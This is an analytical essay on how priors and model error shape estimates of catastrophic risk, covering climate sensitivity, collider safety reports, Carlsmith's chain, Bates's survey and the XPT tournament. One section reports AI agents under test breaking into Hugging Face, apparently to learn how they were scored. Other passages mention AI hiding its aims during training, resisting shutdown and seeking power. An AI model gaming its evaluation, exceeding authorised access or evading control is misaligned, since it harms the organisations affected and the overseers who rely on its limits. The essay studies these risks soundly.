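The best way to make the choice of prior matter less is to add evidence of a different kind. Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds: the physics of individual processes, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. They then repeated the calculation with different priors and with some of the evidence left out. These are their 5% to 95% ranges for S:

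| Evidence | Flat prior on λ | Flat prior on S |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.3–4.7°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Without the physics of processes | 2.0–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |

Changing the prior moves the upper limit by 1°C with all the evidence and by 1.7°C without the process evidence. Both shifts are much smaller than the 14.5°C that Frame and colleagues obtained from a flat prior and much weaker data. Still, Sherwood and colleagues say the evidence on climate sensitivity is not yet strong enough for scientists to ignore the prior, as they can with most ordinary measurements.

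Sherwood and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the flat prior on λ. The overall feedback is the sum of separate feedbacks from clouds, ice and so on. A flat prior on S makes a small total likely, and the most plausible way to get a small total is to assume in advance that the separate feedbacks tend to cancel out. Learning more about ice would then change the estimate for clouds, even without new evidence about clouds. They know of no evidence for such a link.

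Independent evidence narrows the range because a very high sensitivity has to be compatible with all of it. For S to exceed 4.5°C, clouds would have to amplify warming more than satellite data and detailed models indicate. Pollution must also have masked much of the past warming, or recent ocean temperature patterns must have held it back unusually strongly. And the ice age would have to be weaker evidence than it seems, for instance because ice sheets and dust cooled the planet less than expected. Any one of these might be true, but all of them being true would be a considerable coincidence.

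This reasoning fails if the same mistake affects several kinds of evidence. Sherwood and colleagues found one possible shared error, involving the geographical pattern of warming, that could bias both the process evidence and the historical record. Allowing for it widened the range from those two sources only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

Even strong evidence may hardly move someone who starts out almost certain. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*, imagine three experts who see the evidence that Sherwood and colleagues collected. Experts A and B both start with broad priors, though A expects the feedback λ to be weak and B expects it to be stronger. After seeing the evidence, they nearly agree. Expert C starts out almost certain that λ is about 3, which would make S only 1.3°C. The evidence hardly changes C's mind,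 because C's prior gave almost no probability to the values that the evidence supports.

Marvel and Webb suggest combining experts' conclusions by weighting each one by the probability that the expert's prior gave to the observed evidence. When they combine A and C this way, the result is almost identical to A's conclusion. C can still be certain, but C's conclusion gets little weight because C's prior predicted the evidence badly. Because the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the evidence, the method can be used only if the experts committed to their priors before seeing it.

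According to Rovang's *Climate Sensitivity*, the IPCC's most recent full assessment, from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Marvel and Webb note that the panel had only medium confidence in the upper end, largely because the different kinds of evidence did not all support the same limit.

Newer work focuses on Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and what it gives off. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce how fast the imbalance grew between 2001 and 2023. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 30 models with satellite data up to 2025. Most models underestimated the trend, but those with sensitivities of 3°C to 5°C best matched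 the size of the imbalance.

Another 2026 study estimates the short-term response to doubled carbon dioxide, which is smaller than S because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* gives the study's best estimate as 2.25°C, against the IPCC's 1.8°C. Gyuleva, one of the researchers, cautioned that other sources need to confirm the result. Together, the new results mostly count against low sensitivities. They do less to settle how much probability belongs above 6°C, where the choice of prior matters most.

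More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Rovang describes two runs of one climate model with the same emissions, one with a sensitivity of 3°C and the other with 4°C. Their global temperatures differ by less than 0.01°C in 2000 and by 0.18°C in 2025. In that model, a century of perfect thermometer readings would have given a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two sensitivities. Researchers have had to use other evidence to distinguish them, such as evidence from the ice age.

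### When rival accounts of AI predict the same present

In February 2026, one author argued that all the evidence about AI catastrophe resembles those thermometer readings. The author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific account, given the available evidence, leads to roughly the same number. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical. The author argues that the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are "non-canonical" because they mostly reflect the account a person started with.

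The author illustrates this with two ways of thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AI more capable than people to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered with a parable in which the AI is an incoming asteroid. Each comparison makes some futures easy to describe and others complicated. In the first, it might be simplest to imagine institutions keeping AI under control, while in the second disaster is the default. People reasonably give simpler explanations a higher prior, so the way they describe the problem can largely settle where they start. (These are stylised versions. Bostrom's own paper considers probabilities of disaster from 1% to 99% without settling on one.)

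Suppose a gloomy account gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance and a hopeful account gives it 1%. A person who is unsure which is right can take an average, weighted by how much they believe each:

P(catastrophe) = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 1%

Here w is the probability that the gloomy account is correct. Someone with w = 0.8 puts the chance of catastrophe at about 40%, and someone with w = 0.1 puts it at about 6%. If both accounts predict the same progress in AI, the same politics and no catastrophe so far, the likelihood ratio is 1, so w doesn't change and the two people stay at 40% and 6% however much of this evidence they read.

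Another quiet year does change w a little if the gloomy account predicts early trouble. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this year is 10% on the gloomy account and 0.1% on the hopeful one. Getting through the year then has a likelihood ratio, gloomy to hopeful, of about 0.9, and ten such years have a ratio of about 0.35. But if the gloomy account predicts no disaster until AI systems pass some level of ability, quiet years before that point are no evidence against it.

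The author also expects the two sides to draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new AI system finds huge numbers of unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that it can attack anything, and the other that it can help repair everything. The gap between them would then widen about as often as it narrowed. Different priors alone cannot explain this, because people who agree on a likelihood ratio move in the same direction. The two sides must therefore disagree about how probable the news was under each account, and they can at least discuss that disagreement directly.

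One published objection is that the world already contains far more evidence than this allows. People arguing about AI catastrophe rely on views about how algorithms learn, how companies compete and how governments behave, and other facts about the world bear on all of those. The critic believed that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the matter with what is already known, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations as they build superintelligence. The critic also imagined a planet that had never been hit. If its inhabitants saw a moon-sized object heading straight for them, they would be wrong to call their chance of extinction unknowable.

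The author agreed about the planet. Its inhabitants face something unprecedented but know how it works, whereas people dispute how an AI catastrophe would work. Ordinary knowledge may provide a lot of evidence, but that evidence is useless if it doesn't favor one account over another. One account might predict that AI systems will behave well during training while concealing other aims, and a rival might predict that institutions will keep AI safe. The author argued that both can incorporate the best available theories of algorithms and politics and still predict different outcomes. The simulation would not help, because someone with unlimited computing power would still need to know which rules to simulate.

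The mathematics in this argument is sound, but it shows only that the prior stays the same if no available evidence distinguishes between the accounts, which follows immediately from Bayes' rule. Whether any evidence does so for AI is an empirical question. I doubt the author's claim that endings can be swapped freely, because much of the disagreement is about the algorithms themselves. If one side expects ordinary training to produce systems with aims of their own and the other does not, they cannot both adopt the same theory of training, and they should expect different experimental results today.

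Many pieces of weak evidence can also add up to strong evidence. Fifty independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 117. Observations about AI are seldom independent, so their combined ratio would be lower, but it would not necessarily be near 1.

Climate scientists can use the ice age to learn about future warming because S = F/λ links the two, with corrections for how feedbacks differ in a colder world. Marvel and Webb stress that we can learn nothing about the future from the past without such a link. Nobody has an equally trusted formula linking the behaviour of present AI systems to that of much more capable ones. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that evidence about present systems should move estimates of catastrophe, but by much less than a new measurement moves the estimate for an asteroid.

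### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. People worried about AI could easily take this as confirmation, and sceptics could as easily dismiss it as a badly run test.

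How much the break-in should count as evidence depends on the probability each side would have given such an event beforehand. A p(doom) doesn't include that estimate, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that on the gloomy account, training tends to produce agents that override limits in pursuit of a goal, and a break-in of roughly this kind had a 60% chance of happening within a year. Suppose that on the hopeful account, agents mostly respect the limits people set, and the chance was 20%. The likelihood ratio between the accounts is 60/20, or 3.

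For the person who began with w = 0.1, the odds on the gloomy account rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so w becomes 0.25 and their probability of catastrophe rises from about 6% to about 13%. For the person who began with w = 0.8, w rises to 0.92 and the probability of catastrophe rises from about 40% to about 46%. The break-in more than doubles the first person's estimate but raises the second's only slightly. It cannot raise either estimate above 50%, because the probability of catastrophe is only 50% even if the gloomy account is true.

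The result is sensitive to the sceptic's 20%. A sceptic might say that agents told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong thing, and that companies often set up tests carelessly. If these reasons raised the chance of the break-in under the hopeful account to 50%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and the 6% would rise to less than 7%. This is a good reply from someone who expected such accidents all along, but a much weaker one from someone who used to say that AI systems only do what people tell them to do.

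The description of the event matters too. "An AI agent breaks into an outside system during a test" is much broader than "many agents work together to break into an outside system so that they can learn how a test works". The narrower event is less probable under both accounts, but the two probabilities may not fall in the same proportion. Choosing the description after the event lets each side pick the version that suits it. The motive that METR identified could support either side. The agents pursued a goal by unauthorised means, as the gloomy account predicts, but the goal was to do well on a test, which is far more limited than seizing power.

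Multiplying by 3 again for each similar incident would also be wrong. If a second break-in has the same cause as the first, such as a common mistake in how companies isolate their tests, the first has already made the second more likely under both accounts, so the second's likelihood ratio will be closer to 1.

### Naming an observation in advance

A simple way to test whether someone's estimate depends on evidence is to ask them to name, in advance, an observation that would change their odds by a factor of three. When the probability is small, such a change roughly triples it or cuts it to a third.

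An astronomer can pass this test by pointing to the asteroid's position next month. A climate scientist could point to the temperature of the last ice age. Marvel and Webb compare two sets of estimates for that period, one with about 5°C of global cooling and the other with about 6°C. The two sets also differ somewhat on what caused the cooling. With the same simple formula and the same flat prior on λ, the first set puts S between 1.2°C and 3.7°C, and the second puts it between 2.6°C and 4.7°C. A firm result in favour of either set would considerably change the odds of a high sensitivity. Expert C would have trouble naming a realistic finding that would change their odds as much.

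With AI, people also need to work out how far their estimate should move if the observation never comes. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and think a serious break-in by AI agents within a year is 60% likely if catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. A break-in would raise their estimate to 25%. A year without one would be half as probable if catastrophe were coming (40% against 80%), so it should lower their estimate to about 5%. A worrier who is alarmed by every incident but learns nothing from quiet years is not following Bayes' rule, unless they thought an incident very unlikely. Nor is a sceptic who finds quiet years reassuring and explains away every incident.

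The observation can be unlikely. Someone who is rightly confident that an asteroid will miss can still name measurements that would change their mind, even if they never expect to see them. A sceptic about AI might name agents that resist being shut down in ordinary use, after developers have tried hard to train this out of them. A worrier might name several years in which far more capable agents have every opportunity to break out of their limits and never do. Ideally, both sides would agree on the same observations, as is also recommended in the February argument. If someone can't think of anything that would triple or cut their odds, their estimate is their prior, and further evidence is unlikely to change it.

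## Correcting an estimate for the chance that the reasoning is wrong

The reasoning behind a probability estimate may contain a mistake, a possibility known as model error. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, allowing for a mistake usually raises the estimate. But if someone puts the risk from AI at 10% because of a speculative argument, the estimate may become much lower after allowing for a mistake.

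Both corrections are legitimate, so people can easily use only the one that suits them. Someone worried about a catastrophe can argue that safety reports are fallible yet accept a 10% estimate of catastrophe at face value, while a sceptic can dismiss the 10% as guesswork yet treat the physicists' estimate of one in a billion as fact.

### Very small estimates

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

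P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "if", so P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the safety report.

Suppose that figure is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The first term of the sum is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the physicists refined their calculation to one in a trillion.

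A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

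Checking the arithmetic catches only some mistakes. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954, American weapons designers who understood the physics and knew the stakes expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

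The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny. With the same chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% would stay at about 10%. Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

### The collider safety reports

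Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began its experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into the same kind of matter until they had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this record, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

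In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit on the risk adds up to 100% over that period, so it does not rule out the destruction of the Earth.

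The other group, Busza and colleagues, had written that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the remark and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. But Kent understood that the US government had already approved the experiments, based partly on the original version.

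Kent said explicitly that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the risk from strangelets is exactly zero. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) likewise notes that the problems with the safety papers do not imply that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. A critic who turned "at most 120 expected deaths" into "120 expected deaths" would be misusing the limit too.

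The limit also depended on the argument for it being correct. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar's paper. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the paper was meant to rule out. Kent found a possible gap in the argument. If strangelets typically lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, almost all of those made in space would decay before leaving any trace, while those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth.

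Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case didn't account for survivorship bias. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than Dar's limit. So a flawed safety argument can still have the right conclusion.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a different fear, that it would create tiny black holes. Physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever observed one doing so. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore did not rely on evaporation alone. Ord and colleagues describe their case as three arguments, each covering for a failure of the one before:

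- Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, they could be dangerous at the LHC and harmless when cosmic rays made them only if they quickly lost their electric charge. That is probably incompatible with their not evaporating.
- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see.

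A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. The real chance is probably higher because the arguments rely on some of the same physics, but three arguments are still much stronger than a single chain of 30 steps.

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC safety case but did not think it was enough. For illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw in the argument at 1 in 10,000. The chance of catastrophe if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for such a low figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40. Nobody can be sure enough of the physics to justify that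 figure, even though the physics may imply it. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe given a flaw is even one in a billion, the total risk is about 10^−13.

Both colliders have since run for years without destroying the Earth. This does little to settle the dispute, because the same result would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

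### What to believe if the argument fails

The hardest number to choose in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. It is itself a prior, the probability someone would give the catastrophe without the argument. If they set it at 50% because they have no idea what would happen, they can make anything look dangerous. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would then leave a risk of at least 1 in 2,000, whether it was about a collider or dropping a pencil.

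Ord and colleagues reply that dropping the pencil seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the expected losses cancel out. That is a reason not to worry about whether to drop it, but it does not explain why the probability of catastrophe should be low. A simpler answer is that if a proof that pencils are safe contained a mistake, people would still know everything else they know about pencils. They know much less about collisions at energies that no laboratory has tried.

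People have invented numbers of this kind. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have called off the test if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

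If the physicists' report had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, but the risk given a flaw were only one in a million, the total risk would be about two in a billion instead of one in a million. The formula therefore shows that people should not take a tiny estimate literally, but it does not determine how much they should raise it. Anyone who uses the formula to raise a risk estimate has to defend their choice of P(X|not A), as they would any other prior.

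### Rough estimates and the prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a downward correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to choosing charities by multiplying rough guesses together and trusting the result. He compared this to preferring a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

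The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. These reviews act as a prior. If a restaurant guide did the same, the new restaurant's score would fall to 3.97, but the old one's would fall only to 4.70 because it has enough real reviews to outweigh the imaginary ones.

Karnofsky's more general rule is to average the prior and the new estimate, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty. For small probabilities, it makes sense to work in powers of ten, because people's guesses tend to be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. On this scale, 1 in 10,000 is −4 and 1 in 10 is −1.

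Suppose a person's prior is centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of it lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A new argument puts the risk at 10%, or −1, but its error has a standard deviation of 2, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the argument a weight of 1/4:

(1 × −4 + 1/4 × −1) / (1 + 1/4) = −3.4

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.04%. The argument has raised the person's estimate from 0.01%, but it is still far below 10%.

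The same rule raises very low estimates. If the person reads an equally rough argument that the risk is one in a billion (−9), the result is −5, or 1 in 100,000. In both cases the estimate moves toward the prior, and rougher estimates move further. Someone who corrects alarming estimates this way has to apply the same prior to reassuring ones.

A related problem arises when people compare several estimates and pick the most extreme. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased, because the highest estimate is probably too high by chance.

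Suppose three dangers are equally probable, and an analyst's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest of the three estimates will typically be about seven times too high, and the lowest about seven times too low. A campaigner who picks the most alarming risk from a speculative list should therefore expect its estimate to be too high. A company that collects several risk estimates and publishes the lowest should expect that figure to be too low. Moving every estimate toward a reasonable prior before comparing them reduces these errors.

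Karnofsky's correction can go too far if the person who made the estimate has already applied it. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, warns that applying it again counts the prior twice. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", for example, is already a posterior. A sceptic with a lower prior can correct for the difference between the two priors, but should not treat Hubinger's figure as a raw measurement.

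The reply also objects that Karnofsky's examples rely on extreme priors. In one, the prior makes a value equal to the new estimate about 10^22 times less likely than a value of zero. Hardly any argument, however careful, could overcome a prior like that. In a comment on *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky said he had always agreed with its title. He did not think a prior could rule out existential risk charity just because the claimed benefits were enormous.

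### Two kinds of mistake

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the collider paper, said in a comment on the GiveWell essay that he too believed in adjusting estimates toward a prior. Karnofsky replied that Ord's paper assumed some chance that an argument is completely wrong and otherwise accepted its conclusion, a method the essay had argued against. Ord answered that the method was consistent with Bayesian probability, but that the bell-shaped priors in Karnofsky's examples did not suit cases like the collider.

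The two methods can give very different results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the argument behind the 10% estimate is worthless, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. Ord's formula then gives about 5%, compared with 0.04% from Karnofsky's rule. Ord's formula suits an argument that either works or fails completely, such as a calculation from established physical laws. Karnofsky's rule suits an estimate made from many guesses, each of which may be somewhat wrong, and most estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to this kind.

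Even with Ord's formula, the chance that an argument is right has to take account of how surprising its conclusion is. Arguments of a certain kind may be right half the time, but that does not give a startling conclusion from one of them a 50% chance of being true. The reply to Karnofsky gives the example of an invention that might be useless, moderately useful or extremely useful, with a prior of only 1 in 10,000 for "extremely useful". An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. If its answer is "extremely useful", the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability rises only to about 4 in 10,000.

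### The median and the mean

The 0.04% from Karnofsky's rule is a median, meaning the person thinks the true chance is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is about 0.3%. It is higher because a true chance ten times the median would raise the average far more than a true chance one-tenth of the median would lower it.

Whether to take a precaution depends on the mean. Suppose one of ten identical bottles contains a deadly poison and the others contain water. For any one bottle, the chance of dying is either 0% or 100%, and the median of the ten chances is 0%. But someone who drinks from a bottle chosen at random has a 10% chance of dying, which is the mean. Expected loss depends on the mean for the same reason. With eight billion people alive, a 0.04% chance of extinction means about three million expected deaths, and a 0.3% chance means about 25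 million.

These are the results for the same prior and the same 10% estimate, but with different amounts of error:

| Typical error in the estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Factor of 100 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Factor of 10,000 | 0.015% | 0.2% |

The choice of average makes little difference when the estimate is fairly reliable, but when the estimate is very rough, the mean can be about ten times the median. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* similarly argues that averaging a charity's estimated benefit on a logarithmic scale and then converting back understates the expected benefit.

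The mean can depend heavily on unlikely values. In the factor-of-100 case, the person gives only about a 6% chance that the true risk is above 1%, but those values supply about two-thirds of the mean. They come from the far end of a bell curve that the person chose mainly for convenience, and a slightly different curve could change the mean a lot. The median is more stable, and it helps predict what research is likely to find. In this example, there is about an 85% chance that the true risk is below the mean, so further research would probably be reassuring, but that is not a good reason to act as though the research had already been done.

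### Long chains of conditions

Many people estimate the risk from AI by listing everything that has to happen for a catastrophe to occur and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for a catastrophe by 2070. He listed six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Condition | Probability |
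|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, powerful AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
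| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and said his answer varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for every condition, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He invited readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who raises the probability of the first condition to 95% because of AI progress since 2021 gets 7.5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

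Splitting an argument into many steps can bias the estimate downwards. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. If someone never goes above 90%, six steps can give at most about 53%, and twenty at most about 12%. People also struggle to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who would be shocked to see AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage may not think through how badly things must have gone by then, and so may give the next step too low a probability. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three conditions instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

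In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates took the same kind of chain further. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that someone invents AI with human-level general abilities. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then built thousands of artificial forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about one in twenty. The headline result was 1.6%.

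Most of the forecasts were low because a single low answer makes the product small. If one step has a probability of 1%, the product cannot exceed 1% even if every other step is certain. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and recommended more research to find out whether we do.

However, the 1.6% is a geometric mean, so the lowest forecasts pull it down. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was about 9.6%, which is the relevant figure for deciding how much to spend on protection. Both figures are consistent with Bates's claim that a low risk is more likely than not.

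Mixing different people's answers also assumes that their opinions about one step are unrelated to their opinions about the next. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist gives each of them 90%. The optimist's forecast is then close to 0% and the pessimist's is about 53%, with a mean of about 27%. If their answers are mixed at random, the mean falls to about 3%, because most mixtures include several of the optimist's low numbers. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the mean was about 17%.

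A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith noted that AI systems could seize power even if some of his conditions were false, for example if people built them out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out other dangers, including AI that gives too much power to the wrong people. Bates's chain has a step requiring that nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic. The respondents gave that step 62.5%, so multiplying by it removes more than a third of the remaining probability, although many of the excluded cases could be just as deadly.

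If three independent routes to catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the total risk would be about 14%. Someone who examined only one of them, however carefully, would report 5%. Dividing that route into smaller steps would not help them find the other two.

Asking people for the overall probability as well can help find missing routes. Bates's respondents put the risk from out-of-control AI at 23.2% when asked directly, while multiplying their estimates for each step gave 18.7%. For those who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The gap might come from routes that the chain leaves out or from inconsistent answers. Asking respondents to describe a catastrophe that could happen without one of the chain's conditions being met would help distinguish these explanations.

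## Asking people for very small probabilities

Few people have practice telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, but they have to do this when they answer surveys about human extinction. Most of the figures people quote for catastrophic risk come from such surveys. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who replies, and somebody has to combine hundreds of conflicting replies into one number.

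### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to do this well was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, so it closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general.

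Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers asked them to explain their reasons in writing.

Forecasting contests usually pay people for being right, but in 2022 the organisers could not yet check forecasts about 2100. They therefore also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and paid bonuses to those who did so accurately and wrote persuasive arguments. This method, called reciprocal scoring, relies on the idea that the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully yourself. People who do well at it also tend to make better short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts about the end of the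 century, and the method might just reward knowledge of the conventional view.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million. But across experts and superforecasters together, the middle 90% of answers for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every source of risk.

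The discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were reasoning by Bayes' rule. They suggest that participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they would not be shown to be wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

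Different priors could explain why the two groups continued to disagree, but not why their medians hardly moved. People had either heard the arguments before or given them little weight.

The format may also have contributed to the failure to converge. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the subject. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. So the failure to converge does not show that better arguments or a better format would have failed too.

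The 3% also comes from an unusual group of experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the gravest risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the most pessimistic respectable answers. However, the superforecasters had the same material and still gave estimates far below 5%, so the material cannot explain the whole result.

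### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The organisers also surveyed the public. When they asked for the probability of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they instead asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave some very unlikely events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. With eight billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

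The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the survey cannot show which caused the drop, though either plausibly could have. People who answer in whole percentages cannot go below 1% without saying zero, whereas anyone writing "1 in X" can easily add three more zeros. The format may also change how a risk feels. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, report that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller number in the "1 in X" format.

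The examples could matter just as much. A person who has just read the chance of being killed by lightning, and thinks extinction is less likely than that, has to give a tiny number. When the results came out, readers disagreed about which explanation was right, and one offered to bet that the examples mattered more. A survey with four versions could settle the question by testing each format with both common events, such as rolling a five, and rare ones.

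An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller for the experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If the new version lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 750, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become 0.004%. The employee also mentioned a project then under way on forecasting low probabilities, but the institute does not appear to have published a test of this effect on experts since.

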